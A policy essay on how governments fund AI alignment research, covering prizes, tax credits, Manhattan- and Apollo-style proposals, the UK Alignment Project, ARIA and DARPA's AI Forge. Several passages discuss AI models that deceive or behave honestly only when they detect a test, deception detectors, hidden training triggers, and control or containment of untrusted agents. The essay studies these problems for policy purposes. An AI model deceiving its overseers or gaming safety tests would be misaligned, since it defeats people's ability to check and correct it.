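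Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, funded trials and factories up front and promised to buy vaccines once they existed. Its July 2020 contract with Pfizer was close to a pure purchase commitment. The government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine, which it did that December. The programme also backed several types of vaccine at once, so it didn't have to guess which would work.

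Operation Warp Speed probably saved time in developing Covid vaccines, especially by paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But it doesn't prove that governments can buy innovation quickly, as is often claimed, because nobody can know what would have happened without it, and the fastest vaccines relied on decades of earlier research that ordinary grants had supported.

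The programme also had an agreed measure of success. In June 2020 the regulator announced that it expected a vaccine to cut the risk of disease by at least half compared with a placebo, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could show whether one did. The sponsor of any prize or purchase commitment also has to write down the condition for payment before the work starts. If the condition is vague, researchers won't risk their own money, because the sponsor could refuse to pay, but if it is precise and wrong, the sponsor may have to pay for something useless.

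A sponsor might promise to pay for a deception detector that catches 99% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones. But if a model takes a million actions and 100 of them are deceptive, the detector would catch 99 of those and also flag 9,999 honest actions, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Investigators would soon start ignoring the alarms. The sponsor could require far fewer false alarms, but would then need a much larger set of test cases to check that a detector met the standard.

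The sponsor would also need test cases. Nobody has a large collection of cases in which a frontier model is known to have deceived people of its own accord, so the sponsor would have to train models to deceive. A team could then win by detecting traces of that training rather than deception itself. The sponsor could make this harder by keeping the test models secret and using kinds of deception the competitors had never seen, but a detector that passed might still miss deception that arose in some other way.

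DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, had a milder version of this problem. Competitors built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws, which was good evidence that the skill carried over. But programmers can confirm a software flaw by making the program crash, and there is no equally simple way to confirm that an alarm about deception was right.

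Proposals to use these tools for AI have mostly aimed at more capable systems. According to AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in the Senate in February would authorise the NSF to award prizes for AI research and development in general. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye called for a programme to build an AI researcher that could fit ten years of progress into one. He was "certain" that this would take a year with the right coordination, but gave no evidence. His first step was for the government to set definitions, benchmarks and tests. That is sensible, but it is easier for capabilities than for alignment, because a system either solves a capability problem or doesn't.

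### Tax credits

A tax credit needs no selection panel, but the company gets the money only after it has paid for the research, and it bears most of the loss if the work fails. A frontier developer already has the model weights, computing power and staff to study deception, so giving it a credit avoids several of the obstacles that other funding models face.

Tax credits get companies to do more research. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared British companies just above and below the size limit for a more generous credit and found that those entitled to it did more research and took out more patents. But tax credits also give companies an incentive to relabel existing work as research. China offered lower taxes to companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the reported increase in research spending was relabelled.

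Relabelling would probably be easier with alignment research, because tax inspectors would have trouble telling it from product development. The same problem would make a legal minimum for safety research hard to enforce.

The design of the credit also affects how much extra research the government gets for its money. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on alignment and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government gives up $22 million in tax to get $10 million of extra research. If the credit covered only spending above the previous level, the same $10 million would cost $2 million. The main US research credit already works roughly this way, by comparing a company's spending with a base amount.

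Even a well-designed tax credit would do little for researchers outside the big companies. Universities and non-profit laboratories pay little or no tax on their research. Unless the government pays the credit in cash, a loss-making start-up gets nothing until it turns a profit. A requirement to publish would stop developers from claiming the credit for methods they kept secret, though they might then prefer to claim it for work they didn't mind sharing.

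### Manhattan or Apollo

Some advocates think all of these are too small. Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed a much bigger project in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. It would build data centres cut off from outside networks and require companies to train their riskiest models there. The project would also let academics study the insides of large models and give the government computing power to train models for its own use.

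Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. He also wanted researchers to deliberately train models to behave badly, which he considered too risky for a private company. He argued that people would then learn how such systems fail years before they reached the market. He accepted that this might create a superintelligence by accident, but thought it better to find out under controlled conditions. Anyone who wants to delay such systems will object that the government would be funding their development.

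Cost estimates have also risen. Hammond put the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money and the training of GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so he thought several billion dollars would put the government well ahead of the companies. Two years later, Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027, about four times Hammond's figure for the whole Manhattan Project.

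Hammond's plan to let academics study large models doesn't depend on any of this. A government could arrange access to models that companies had already trained, which would cost much less and remove the main obstacle for a university group working on deception.

After a US commission recommended a project like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer, wrote in *Lawfare* that they preferred the Apollo programme as a model. They think a secret military programme would concentrate power, feed public distrust and provoke a race that China might win. Apollo was civilian and public, and it trained a generation of engineers. They estimate that each project took about 0.4% of GDP a year, which would be $100 billion today.

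Their argument for openness applies to alignment methods too. But safety and security research is only one of their programme's seven aims, which include energy production, data and diplomacy. If advocates won an Apollo programme for AI, most of its budget might go to building AI. Even so, 4% of that budget would exceed the $3.6 billion a year that Fox's Global Alignment Fund might raise.

A government could keep only part of the research secret. For example, it could publish methods for detecting deception but withhold the weights of the models researchers tested them on.

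The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a defined end product, which alignment may lack. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb that exploded, and it tested one successfully in July 1945. Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Failures along the way were also clear. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos measured how often their plutonium atoms split by themselves, realised that their simplest design for a plutonium bomb couldn't work, and abandoned it within weeks. An alignment programme has no equivalent of the explosion or the landing. A model that passes every test of honesty may be honest, or it may behave honestly only when it detects a test, and researchers would have to settle this again for each new model.

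Researchers would also be harder to recruit now than they were for the Manhattan Project. Physicists moved to Los Alamos in the 1940s because there was a war. The Washington Examiner describes a workshop where forecasters and policy experts doubted that the US government could run AI development directly, because the talent works for private companies.

A large programme could still pursue several approaches at once because nobody knows which will work, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of making bomb material. It could also separate out the parts of alignment that do have an end product, such as a computing centre that keeps a hostile model contained or a shutdown mechanism that works in every trial. The table matches kinds of alignment work to funding models on this basis.

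| Kind of alignment work | Model that fits best | Why | What the government needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and early ideas | Peer-reviewed grants | Many small bets, published results | Short forms, and some money for proposals that divide reviewers |
| New methods for detecting deception | Programme run by a manager | Can compare rival methods and drop weak ones | A developer willing to provide a model, and a separate team to set the tests |
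| Studies of confidential frontier models | Government laboratory | Can protect weights and keep long records | Competitive pay, and a right of access that doesn't depend on goodwill |
| Training models with known faults for others to study | Government laboratory, or a pooled international one for smaller models | Costly equipment that many teams can share | A large computing budget and rules on who may use the models |
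| Finding planted triggers, or containing a hostile model | Prize | Judges can check success directly | Secret test cases, and some money up front for poorer teams |
| Putting a proven monitor into wide use | Purchase commitment | Rewards a product that works at scale | Agreed limits on missed cases and false alarms |
| Routine reliability work inside companies | Tax credit, if anything | Companies have the models and the staff | A definition that inspectors can apply, and credit only for extra spending |

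## What Britain and other countries have funded

In Britain, AISI gives grants through the Alignment Project, a fund it shares with other governments, companies and charities, and ARIA runs a larger programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Elsewhere, much of the public money for AI safety goes to national institutes that test AI systems or advise governments. It is often hard to tell how much of that money pays for alignment research.

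### The Alignment Project's first round

The British government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors would back companies with alignment products to sell. This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12 million. That is a much narrower count than the $63.6 million McAleese found for the foundation in 2024.

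AISI kept the first application form short. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60.

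At most 7.5% of applicants won funding, compared with 26% at the US National Science Foundation in 2021, but most of those who failed had filled in only a short form. If the short form took two days and a full proposal took 20, the 800 applicants spent about 3,600 days applying. They would have spent 16,000 days if all of them had written full proposals.

AISI received more good proposals than it had money to fund. It planned to announce its decisions by 19 November, but on 27 November Irving (2025), then its chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several others then joined. On 20 February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced 60 awards in eight countries and total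 funding of over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The extra £12 million nearly closed the gap Irving had described, but 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals received no funding. Reviewers may have rejected some of them after reading them more closely, or the funded projects may have been the more expensive ones. Part of the £27 million may also have been computing credits or investment rather than cash. If it was all grant money, the average award was about £450,000.

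DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development. The comparison is a fair measure of priorities, but a government can learn little from it about whether the grants are worth making, because a mathematician with two doctoral students costs the same however much OpenAI spends on chips.

### The second round that didn't open

In February 2026, AISI and the government both promised a second round that summer. By mid-August, applications were still closed, and AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason on the page.

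There are two plausible explanations. By then AISI was describing the £27 million as already awarded, so a second round would have needed new contributions. Several of the people who ran the first round had also left. Irving and two colleagues from AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit laboratory, and Resolution expected more of the AISI team to follow. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departure would have made another round harder to run, but the only evidence that it was the cause is the timing.

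Resolution soon had far more money than the fund its founders had run. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in firm funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The firm part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while AISI took more than five months from its application deadline to the public announcement. AISI's task was slower because it had to compare 800 proposals and raise more money, while the foundation was assessing one team with a well-known leader.

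The founders also changed their approach. The Alignment Project spread its money over 60 teams, while the founders want Resolution to bring 40 to 80 people into one organisation. They argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, separate groups that share ideas every six months will get very few chances to learn from one another. One organisation may learn faster, but its researchers are also more likely to make the same mistakes. The founders plan to limit this risk by giving research directors a lot of independence.

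The episode shows how much a government grant programme can depend on a few specialists. AISI could hire Irving from the AI industry, but a philanthropy could then fund him to do something larger, with salaries that Resolution describes as well above academic and non-profit norms. To survive such departures, a state fund needs a budget for several rounds and more than one person who can judge the proposals.

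### How the grants work

AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether somebody could use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five tests, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI stated no preference for experiments over theory, and many of the winners work in mathematics or economics.

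Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that sponsors couldn't argue for projects they had helped design. A selection board chose the winners. Sponsors keep in touch with the winning teams, typically through monthly calls.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on agreed milestones. This limits the public money lost if a project stalls, but a team that spends £30,000 a month on salaries must cover the first £30,000 itself. A large university can do that easily, though a new non-profit may not have the money. AISI was willing to make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, and to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could manage the grant.

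The grants are also short. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. The shorter period would fit between a November decision and the end of the government's financial year in March, although AISI didn't give that as the reason. The fund can pay doctoral students while they work on a project, but it isn't meant to cover a whole doctorate, so it does less to train new researchers than a longer grant would.

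Companies could apply on different terms. They might receive investment in return for shares, and British subsidy rules could exclude any that had already received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years. No recipient may spend the money on lobbying.

Researchers could ask for credits to rent computing power or to send requests to commercial models. These credits don't give them access to a model's activations, so work on detecting deception inside a frontier model would still need its developer's help.

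### Three of the projects

One grant went to LawZero for "Scientist AI", its planned system without goals of its own. One component proposes explanations and a second checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another component traces where information on the web came from and estimates how far to trust it, to help the model separate fact from opinion. The design depends on the written exchange reflecting how the system reaches its conclusions, which researchers would have to test.

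The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that participants with their own aims still produce a good result. They are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and studying what a system's owner should let it remember. Unlike an employee, an AI agent could be presented with the same temptation a thousand times and have its memory erased after each, so that it never learned which temptations were tests.

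Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and researchers can't easily predict which set today's optimisers will find. Silverstein and a colleague developed a method whose results follow a known probability distribution, so in principle a developer could calculate which kinds of solution were likely and steer training towards aligned ones. The project will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, so it could help capabilities research.

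It is too early to judge the projects by their results. A one-year project that began when the government announced the awards would finish in February 2027. Each team must then send AISI a final report, and AISI will check whether the team delivered what it promised. The application guidance doesn't commit AISI to publishing these reports or having outsiders review them. Without publication or outside review, other governments would find it harder to learn from the fund.

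In October 2025 AISI's own staff released ControlArena, free software for running experiments on AI control. Irving wrote that researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research were using it. He was describing his own institute's work, but adoption by outside laboratories is better evidence of usefulness than the number of papers.

### Whose money it was

British taxpayers paid only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, though the government often presents the project as a British achievement. The table groups the backers that AISI lists.

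| Kind of backer | Backers | Sums in the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | None for any single body |
| Canadian and Australian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
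| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

OpenAI contributed about 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which leaves roughly £21.4 million from everyone else. The British public share must be lower than that, because other companies, charities and foreign governments also contributed. Advocates who call the project a £27 million government programme therefore overstate what the state has spent.

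### What developers gain by paying in

OpenAI now contributes to a fund that AISI runs. AISI also tests OpenAI's models, needs developers' cooperation for its testing, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These ties could make it reluctant to fund work that embarrasses a backer.

The timing makes it unlikely that OpenAI shaped the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, and AISI had picked out the promising ones by late November, when it was still looking for money. OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence the selection process and just lets AISI fund more of the projects that reviewers have already approved. The grant pays outside researchers, so AISI doesn't depend on it for its own salaries.

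The fund's rules still give backers some room for influence. According to AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may score full applications by its own criteria. A company could therefore fund the approved projects it liked and leave the rest to compete for public money. Anthropic and AWS also joined at the launch, before anyone had applied, so the argument from timing doesn't apply to them. Outsiders could check for such influence only if they knew which backer paid for which project.

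AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on who is funding the project, and advises researchers to ask the funder about any requirements before they release results. An AI company that funds a project could benefit from delaying a paper showing that its model's safety training fails under certain conditions, even if it had no say in choosing the project. There is no evidence that any funder has delayed a paper for this reason, but a guaranteed right to publish would be a better safeguard than case-by-case decisions.

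Some of the fund's seven advisers also have ties to developers or recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's research focus but don't necessarily choose projects, and AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. AISI also keeps research sponsors off the panel, which prevents favouritism by its own staff but doesn't address conflicts involving companies.

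LawZero's grant is also mildly reassuring. It came from a fund whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Bengio wants to build a kind of AI very different from the agents those companies sell.

In return for these risks, the fund got enough money from OpenAI for about 12 more average-sized projects, but apparently no access to the inner workings of frontier models. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that requires such access, while independent researchers can explore theory and unusual ideas. That division makes some sense, but it leaves each company to investigate its own most advanced models. A government in AISI's position could ask developers for research access as well as money.

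### AISI's other grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, mostly funded work on protecting society from the effects of AI. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects that received up to £200,000 each, so the scheme cost at most £4 million. The projects include studies of disinformation during security emergencies, the use of AI in courts, and the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable devices. Judging by the titles, about five concern how AI agents make choices, cooperate or operate safely, which is close to alignment. In one, Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang of Oxford are studying how AI should handle hard choices, where neither option is clearly better.

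The scheme relied much more on outside reviewers than the Alignment Project's first stage did. More than 150 of them cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. This probably brought in a wider range of views but took more of the reviewers' time to award a small amount of money.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, including cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some of this could overlap with AI control, but stopping criminals from misusing a model is a different problem from stopping the model from misbehaving. According to AISI's *Grants*, proposals had to be for research that wouldn't happen without the funding. That is the right condition for public money, although applicants have an incentive to claim they meet it. AISI aimed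 to decide within about ten weeks and encouraged rejected applicants to apply to the Alignment Project.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is Britain's largest identifiable public commitment to alignment, broadly defined. Transformer puts it at £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total from all its backers. The two sums may overlap slightly, because ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project.

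The programme aims to give AI systems safety guarantees closer to those engineers demand of a bridge. Researchers first write a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system will act, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. The AI then proposes a plan and a proof that, in the model, the plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the plan goes ahead only if the proof is valid. An AI that managed an electricity grid, for example, might have to prove that its instructions would keep the voltage within safe limits.

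This would let people use a system they didn't fully trust, which makes it a form of AI control. But the guarantee covers only what the mathematical model includes. A proof about voltages, for example, wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an engineer to switch off an alarm. Writing a good enough model is much harder for a task like running a company than for running a power grid, so the approach may work best in narrow engineering settings.

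ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (proving that software meets a specification), category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) and the social side of introducing such systems. Some of this work is only distantly related to today's language models, so the full £59 million shouldn't count as research on them.

### Other governments

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which supports outside research as well as work inside government. Australia committed about A$30 million to its own institute in late 2025, mainly to test AI systems and advise regulators. Also in 2025, the European Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with assessing dangerous capabilities, including loss of control. This testing supports enforcement of the EU's AI Act and could reveal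 alignment problems, but the money doesn't fund work to solve them.

The overall budgets of the AI safety bodies in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and China would be a poor guide to their spending on alignment. Singapore put S$50 million into its Digital Trust Centre in 2022, two years before it made the centre its AI safety institute, so the money also covered privacy technology and other work. Japan's institute has focused on guidance for evaluating AI systems, and South Korea's is part of a government electronics laboratory. China launched a network of existing institutions in 2025 to represent it in international discussions of AI safety.

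| Programme | Size | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, part of it public | Alignment research, including control |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Alignment research in the broad sense, with mathematical tools and applications |
| Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million | General AI safety |
| Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 per project | AI security, with some overlap with control |
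| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | A mixture of research and testing |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | About A$30 million | Testing and advice |
| European Commission contracts | About €9 million | Testing |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Trust and privacy technology, later also AI safety |
| Canadian and German support for LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Alignment research and the computing for it |

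The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero is roughly six times the size of the Alignment Project, and it supports one laboratory with one main idea. LawZero also has a grant from the Alignment Project, so three governments are now backing Bengio's approach, which is to build a system without goals of its own. They will have chosen well if such a system turns out to be safe and useful. But if it proves much less capable than the agents companies already sell, developers may ignore it, and most of the largest public investment in alignment outside the United States will have gone to a method that few people use.

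## What the United States has funded

Two American research programmes come closest to what advocates of public funding want. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a grant programme for AI safety, partly with philanthropic money. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a programme for university research on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. The NSF programme has ended, and AI Forge doesn't appear to have made any awards yet.

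### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, offered $20 million over two fiscal years for about nine awards a year. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, has at least one part that learns from data. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. These grants last long enough to pay for most of a doctorate, but the Alignment Project's grants in Britain usually don't.

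Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million towards the programme. If no other charity contributed, the government paid three dollars for every philanthropic dollar. The call came after a year of negotiation, according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

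Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. A team working on a delivery robot might have promised that the robot would never come within a metre of a pedestrian, assumed dry pavements, and tested the claim in simulation and then on a real robot. NSF also ruled out any project that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. That rule would have excluded several of the ten studies that AE Studio listed as examples of profitable alignment.

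NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Only two of NSF's project descriptions are clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety limits on what such systems generate. Most of the other projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. University of Virginia researchers proposed to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, then improve it to prevent the same failures. A Princeton team planned a supervisory system that monitors a robot and intervenes before it does something unsafe.

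Some of this work could help with language models. The University of Wisconsin–Madison project on detecting unfamiliar data, for example, might lead to a monitor that detects when a chatbot receives a request unlike anything in its training, but researchers would have to show that the method still works on language models. The call's requirement for exact definitions probably favoured physical systems, for the same reason that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme may work best in narrow engineering settings. The first applications were also due in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when few university groups had much experience with language model safety. A similar call would probably attract very different proposals now.

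The last deadline was in January 2024. NSF has since archived the programme and doesn't appear to have opened another call. Some of the four-year projects may run until 2028, but a team that finishes sooner can't apply to the programme for money to continue its work.

### AI Forge's rules and budget

AI Forge began as a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of problems, which DARPA published in June as a guide for universities. The guide, *AI Forge*, sets five challenges in each of the three research areas, and DARPA plans to update it every six months.

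The non-profit Riverside Research administers the programme. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, explains the procedure. A university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one of the challenges. A Governing Council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and each winning team has 12 months to do the work before demonstrating its results to the Council. DARPA expects a new cycle about every six months.

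The short abstract saves applicants time, but each university can submit only one per cycle, even though Berkeley or MIT may have several groups with good ideas. National laboratories can't take part at all, and a non-profit such as Redwood Research can join only as a university's partner. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval. These nationality rules are a constraint in American computer science, where a large share of doctoral students come from abroad.

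DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more in its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). GovSignals gives a limit of $1.5 million per award for the first cycle, which includes salaries and overheads but excludes computing.

The only total budget figure for AI Forge is $40 million, from a press release by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, reproduces the release. DARPA's and NSF's own descriptions of the programme don't include a total. The release attributes the money to an agreement between the department and NSF, but doesn't give the number of years covered or each side's share. If all of it went to projects at the $1.5 million ceiling, it would fund 26.

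AI Forge projects are shorter than those in an ordinary defence research programme. In October 2026, the department awarded 20 university teams an average of $7.5 million each over five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. That is $1.5 million a year, the same as the AI Forge limit, but for five times as long. A professor who wins an AI Forge award may need two or three of the 12 months just to hire people. Short projects let DARPA drop a poor idea quickly, and AI research changes so fast that a five-year plan might be out of date by its second year. However, short projects are a poor way to train new researchers or develop a theory.

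### The response so far

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, which it takes as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The number shows that universities are interested, but not how many good projects they could offer. DARPA accepted one response of up to eight pages from each university, and asked about staff, facilities, past work and how fast the university could sign a contract. Any large research university has a reason to answer such a request. The Alignment Project's applications are better evidence of demand because applicants had to describe specific research.

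The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that time the platform listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. In late October, DARPA's page still listed no winners.

The Action Plan recommended the programme in July 2025. Britain launched the Alignment Project the same month and had announced 60 awards by February 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DARPA, which began with a sentence in a policy document, while AISI already had money and a team. It still suggests that advocates who win a recommendation can expect to wait more than a year before any researcher is paid.

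### What frontier developers give and get

DARPA wants frontier developers to do more than advise. In its guide, it promises universities access to "frontier-scale compute and models", and NSF describes a forum in which companies, universities and officials jointly fund and guide the projects. If universities get this access, it would remove the main obstacle for academics.

It is unclear how much access the teams will get. In the first cycle, they work through the cloud and estimate how many computing or model credits they need. Neither DARPA nor GovSignals specifies whether developers will also let teams see a model's activations. Teams need activations to find the mechanism inside a model that caused a decision, but they don't need them for one of the challenges, which is to trace the cause of an agent's failure from its outward behaviour alone.

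In return, DARPA offers the companies credibility in national security, influence over how the government will verify AI systems, and help from university researchers. The companies that attended the workshop also helped choose the problems. DARPA told universities that company representatives who joined the forum might read their responses. Developers know where their systems fail, so their advice is valuable, but they may prefer problems whose solutions they can use over studies that would embarrass them. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but no companies, and it doesn't name the members of the Governing Council, so outsiders can't tell whether developers will vote on which projects to fund.

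Despite the security framing, teams have to share what they produce, preferably under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software. This fits the public-good argument well, because a developer that helped a university build a good monitor couldn't then keep it from rivals.

### How far the challenges match alignment problems

Advocates of alignment research would recognise most of AI Forge's agenda. DARPA defines "AI control" as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is broader than the definition alignment researchers use, and close to a definition of alignment. The table covers ten of the 15 challenges.

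| What AI Forge asks for | Related alignment problem | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions | Interpretability | Close |
| Trace an agent's goals, plans and use of tools | Interpretability of agents | Close |
| Train models to notice their own uncertainty and ask for help | Systems that pursue something other than what people intended | Close |
| Contain an agent on the assumption that it can't be trusted | AI control | Close |
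| Correct or stop an agent while it is working | AI control | Close |
| Design tests that predict real behaviour and that agents can't game | Systems that behave well only when tested | Close |
| Check AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Supervision of systems more capable than people | Partial; limited to science |
| Withstand poisoned training data | Hidden triggers for bad behaviour | Partial; assumes that an enemy planted them |
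| Keep a group of agents working when some are compromised | Failures among interacting agents | Partial; assumes an attacker |
| Protect systems that go on learning in the field | Changes in a system's behaviour after release | Weak; mainly a defence against attackers |

The guide is also more ambitious than the Action Plan about future systems. DARPA wants research on control to lay the groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". Its challenge on AI-generated science addresses how to judge an answer that nobody is smart enough to check, which alignment researchers have worried about for years. DARPA suggests using AI systems as judges, then testing whether the judges are reliable.

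DARPA judges solutions partly by their military usefulness. It wants containment that doesn't reduce "mission effectiveness" and corrections that don't disrupt fast-moving operations. It might therefore prefer a method that made an agent slightly safer without slowing it to one that made it much safer but halved its speed. That preference is sensible for military equipment, since an army won't use a monitor that gets in the way, but less sensible for research on a system whose failure could be catastrophic, where people might accept a large loss of speed.

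The difference is sharper in the challenge on continual learning. A system that keeps learning after release is harder to vouch for because the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so it asks researchers to secure such systems rather than to study whether anyone should deploy them. Someone worried about losing control of AI might want the question of deployment studied first. NSF and DARPA also hope that the programme as a whole will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

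DARPA says private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for military certification or for theories of how models work, but less so for containing agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, developers had an obvious commercial reason to build better containment, so public money for it may add less to what companies would do anyway.

A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, shared the announcement, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, and called the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. That is a reasonable hope for the methods in the upper half of the table. The programme will offer less to researchers who work on mathematical theory, or on systems that nobody has built yet, because each project ends with a demonstration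 after a year.

### Whether CAISSI could manage research money

The third partner in AI Forge is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is the nearest American equivalent of AISI, but it would currently struggle to spend a grant budget like AISI's well, which matters because advocates might want Congress to give it one.

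In November, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

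Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

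Others think closeness to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. That could happen, since an office whose work the president's staff use every week is easier to defend in a budget negotiation than one they have never heard of. So far, though, the centre's allocation is still $10 million. Money won this way could also disappear when the president loses interest or leaves office, so a laboratory can't plan a four-year project around it.

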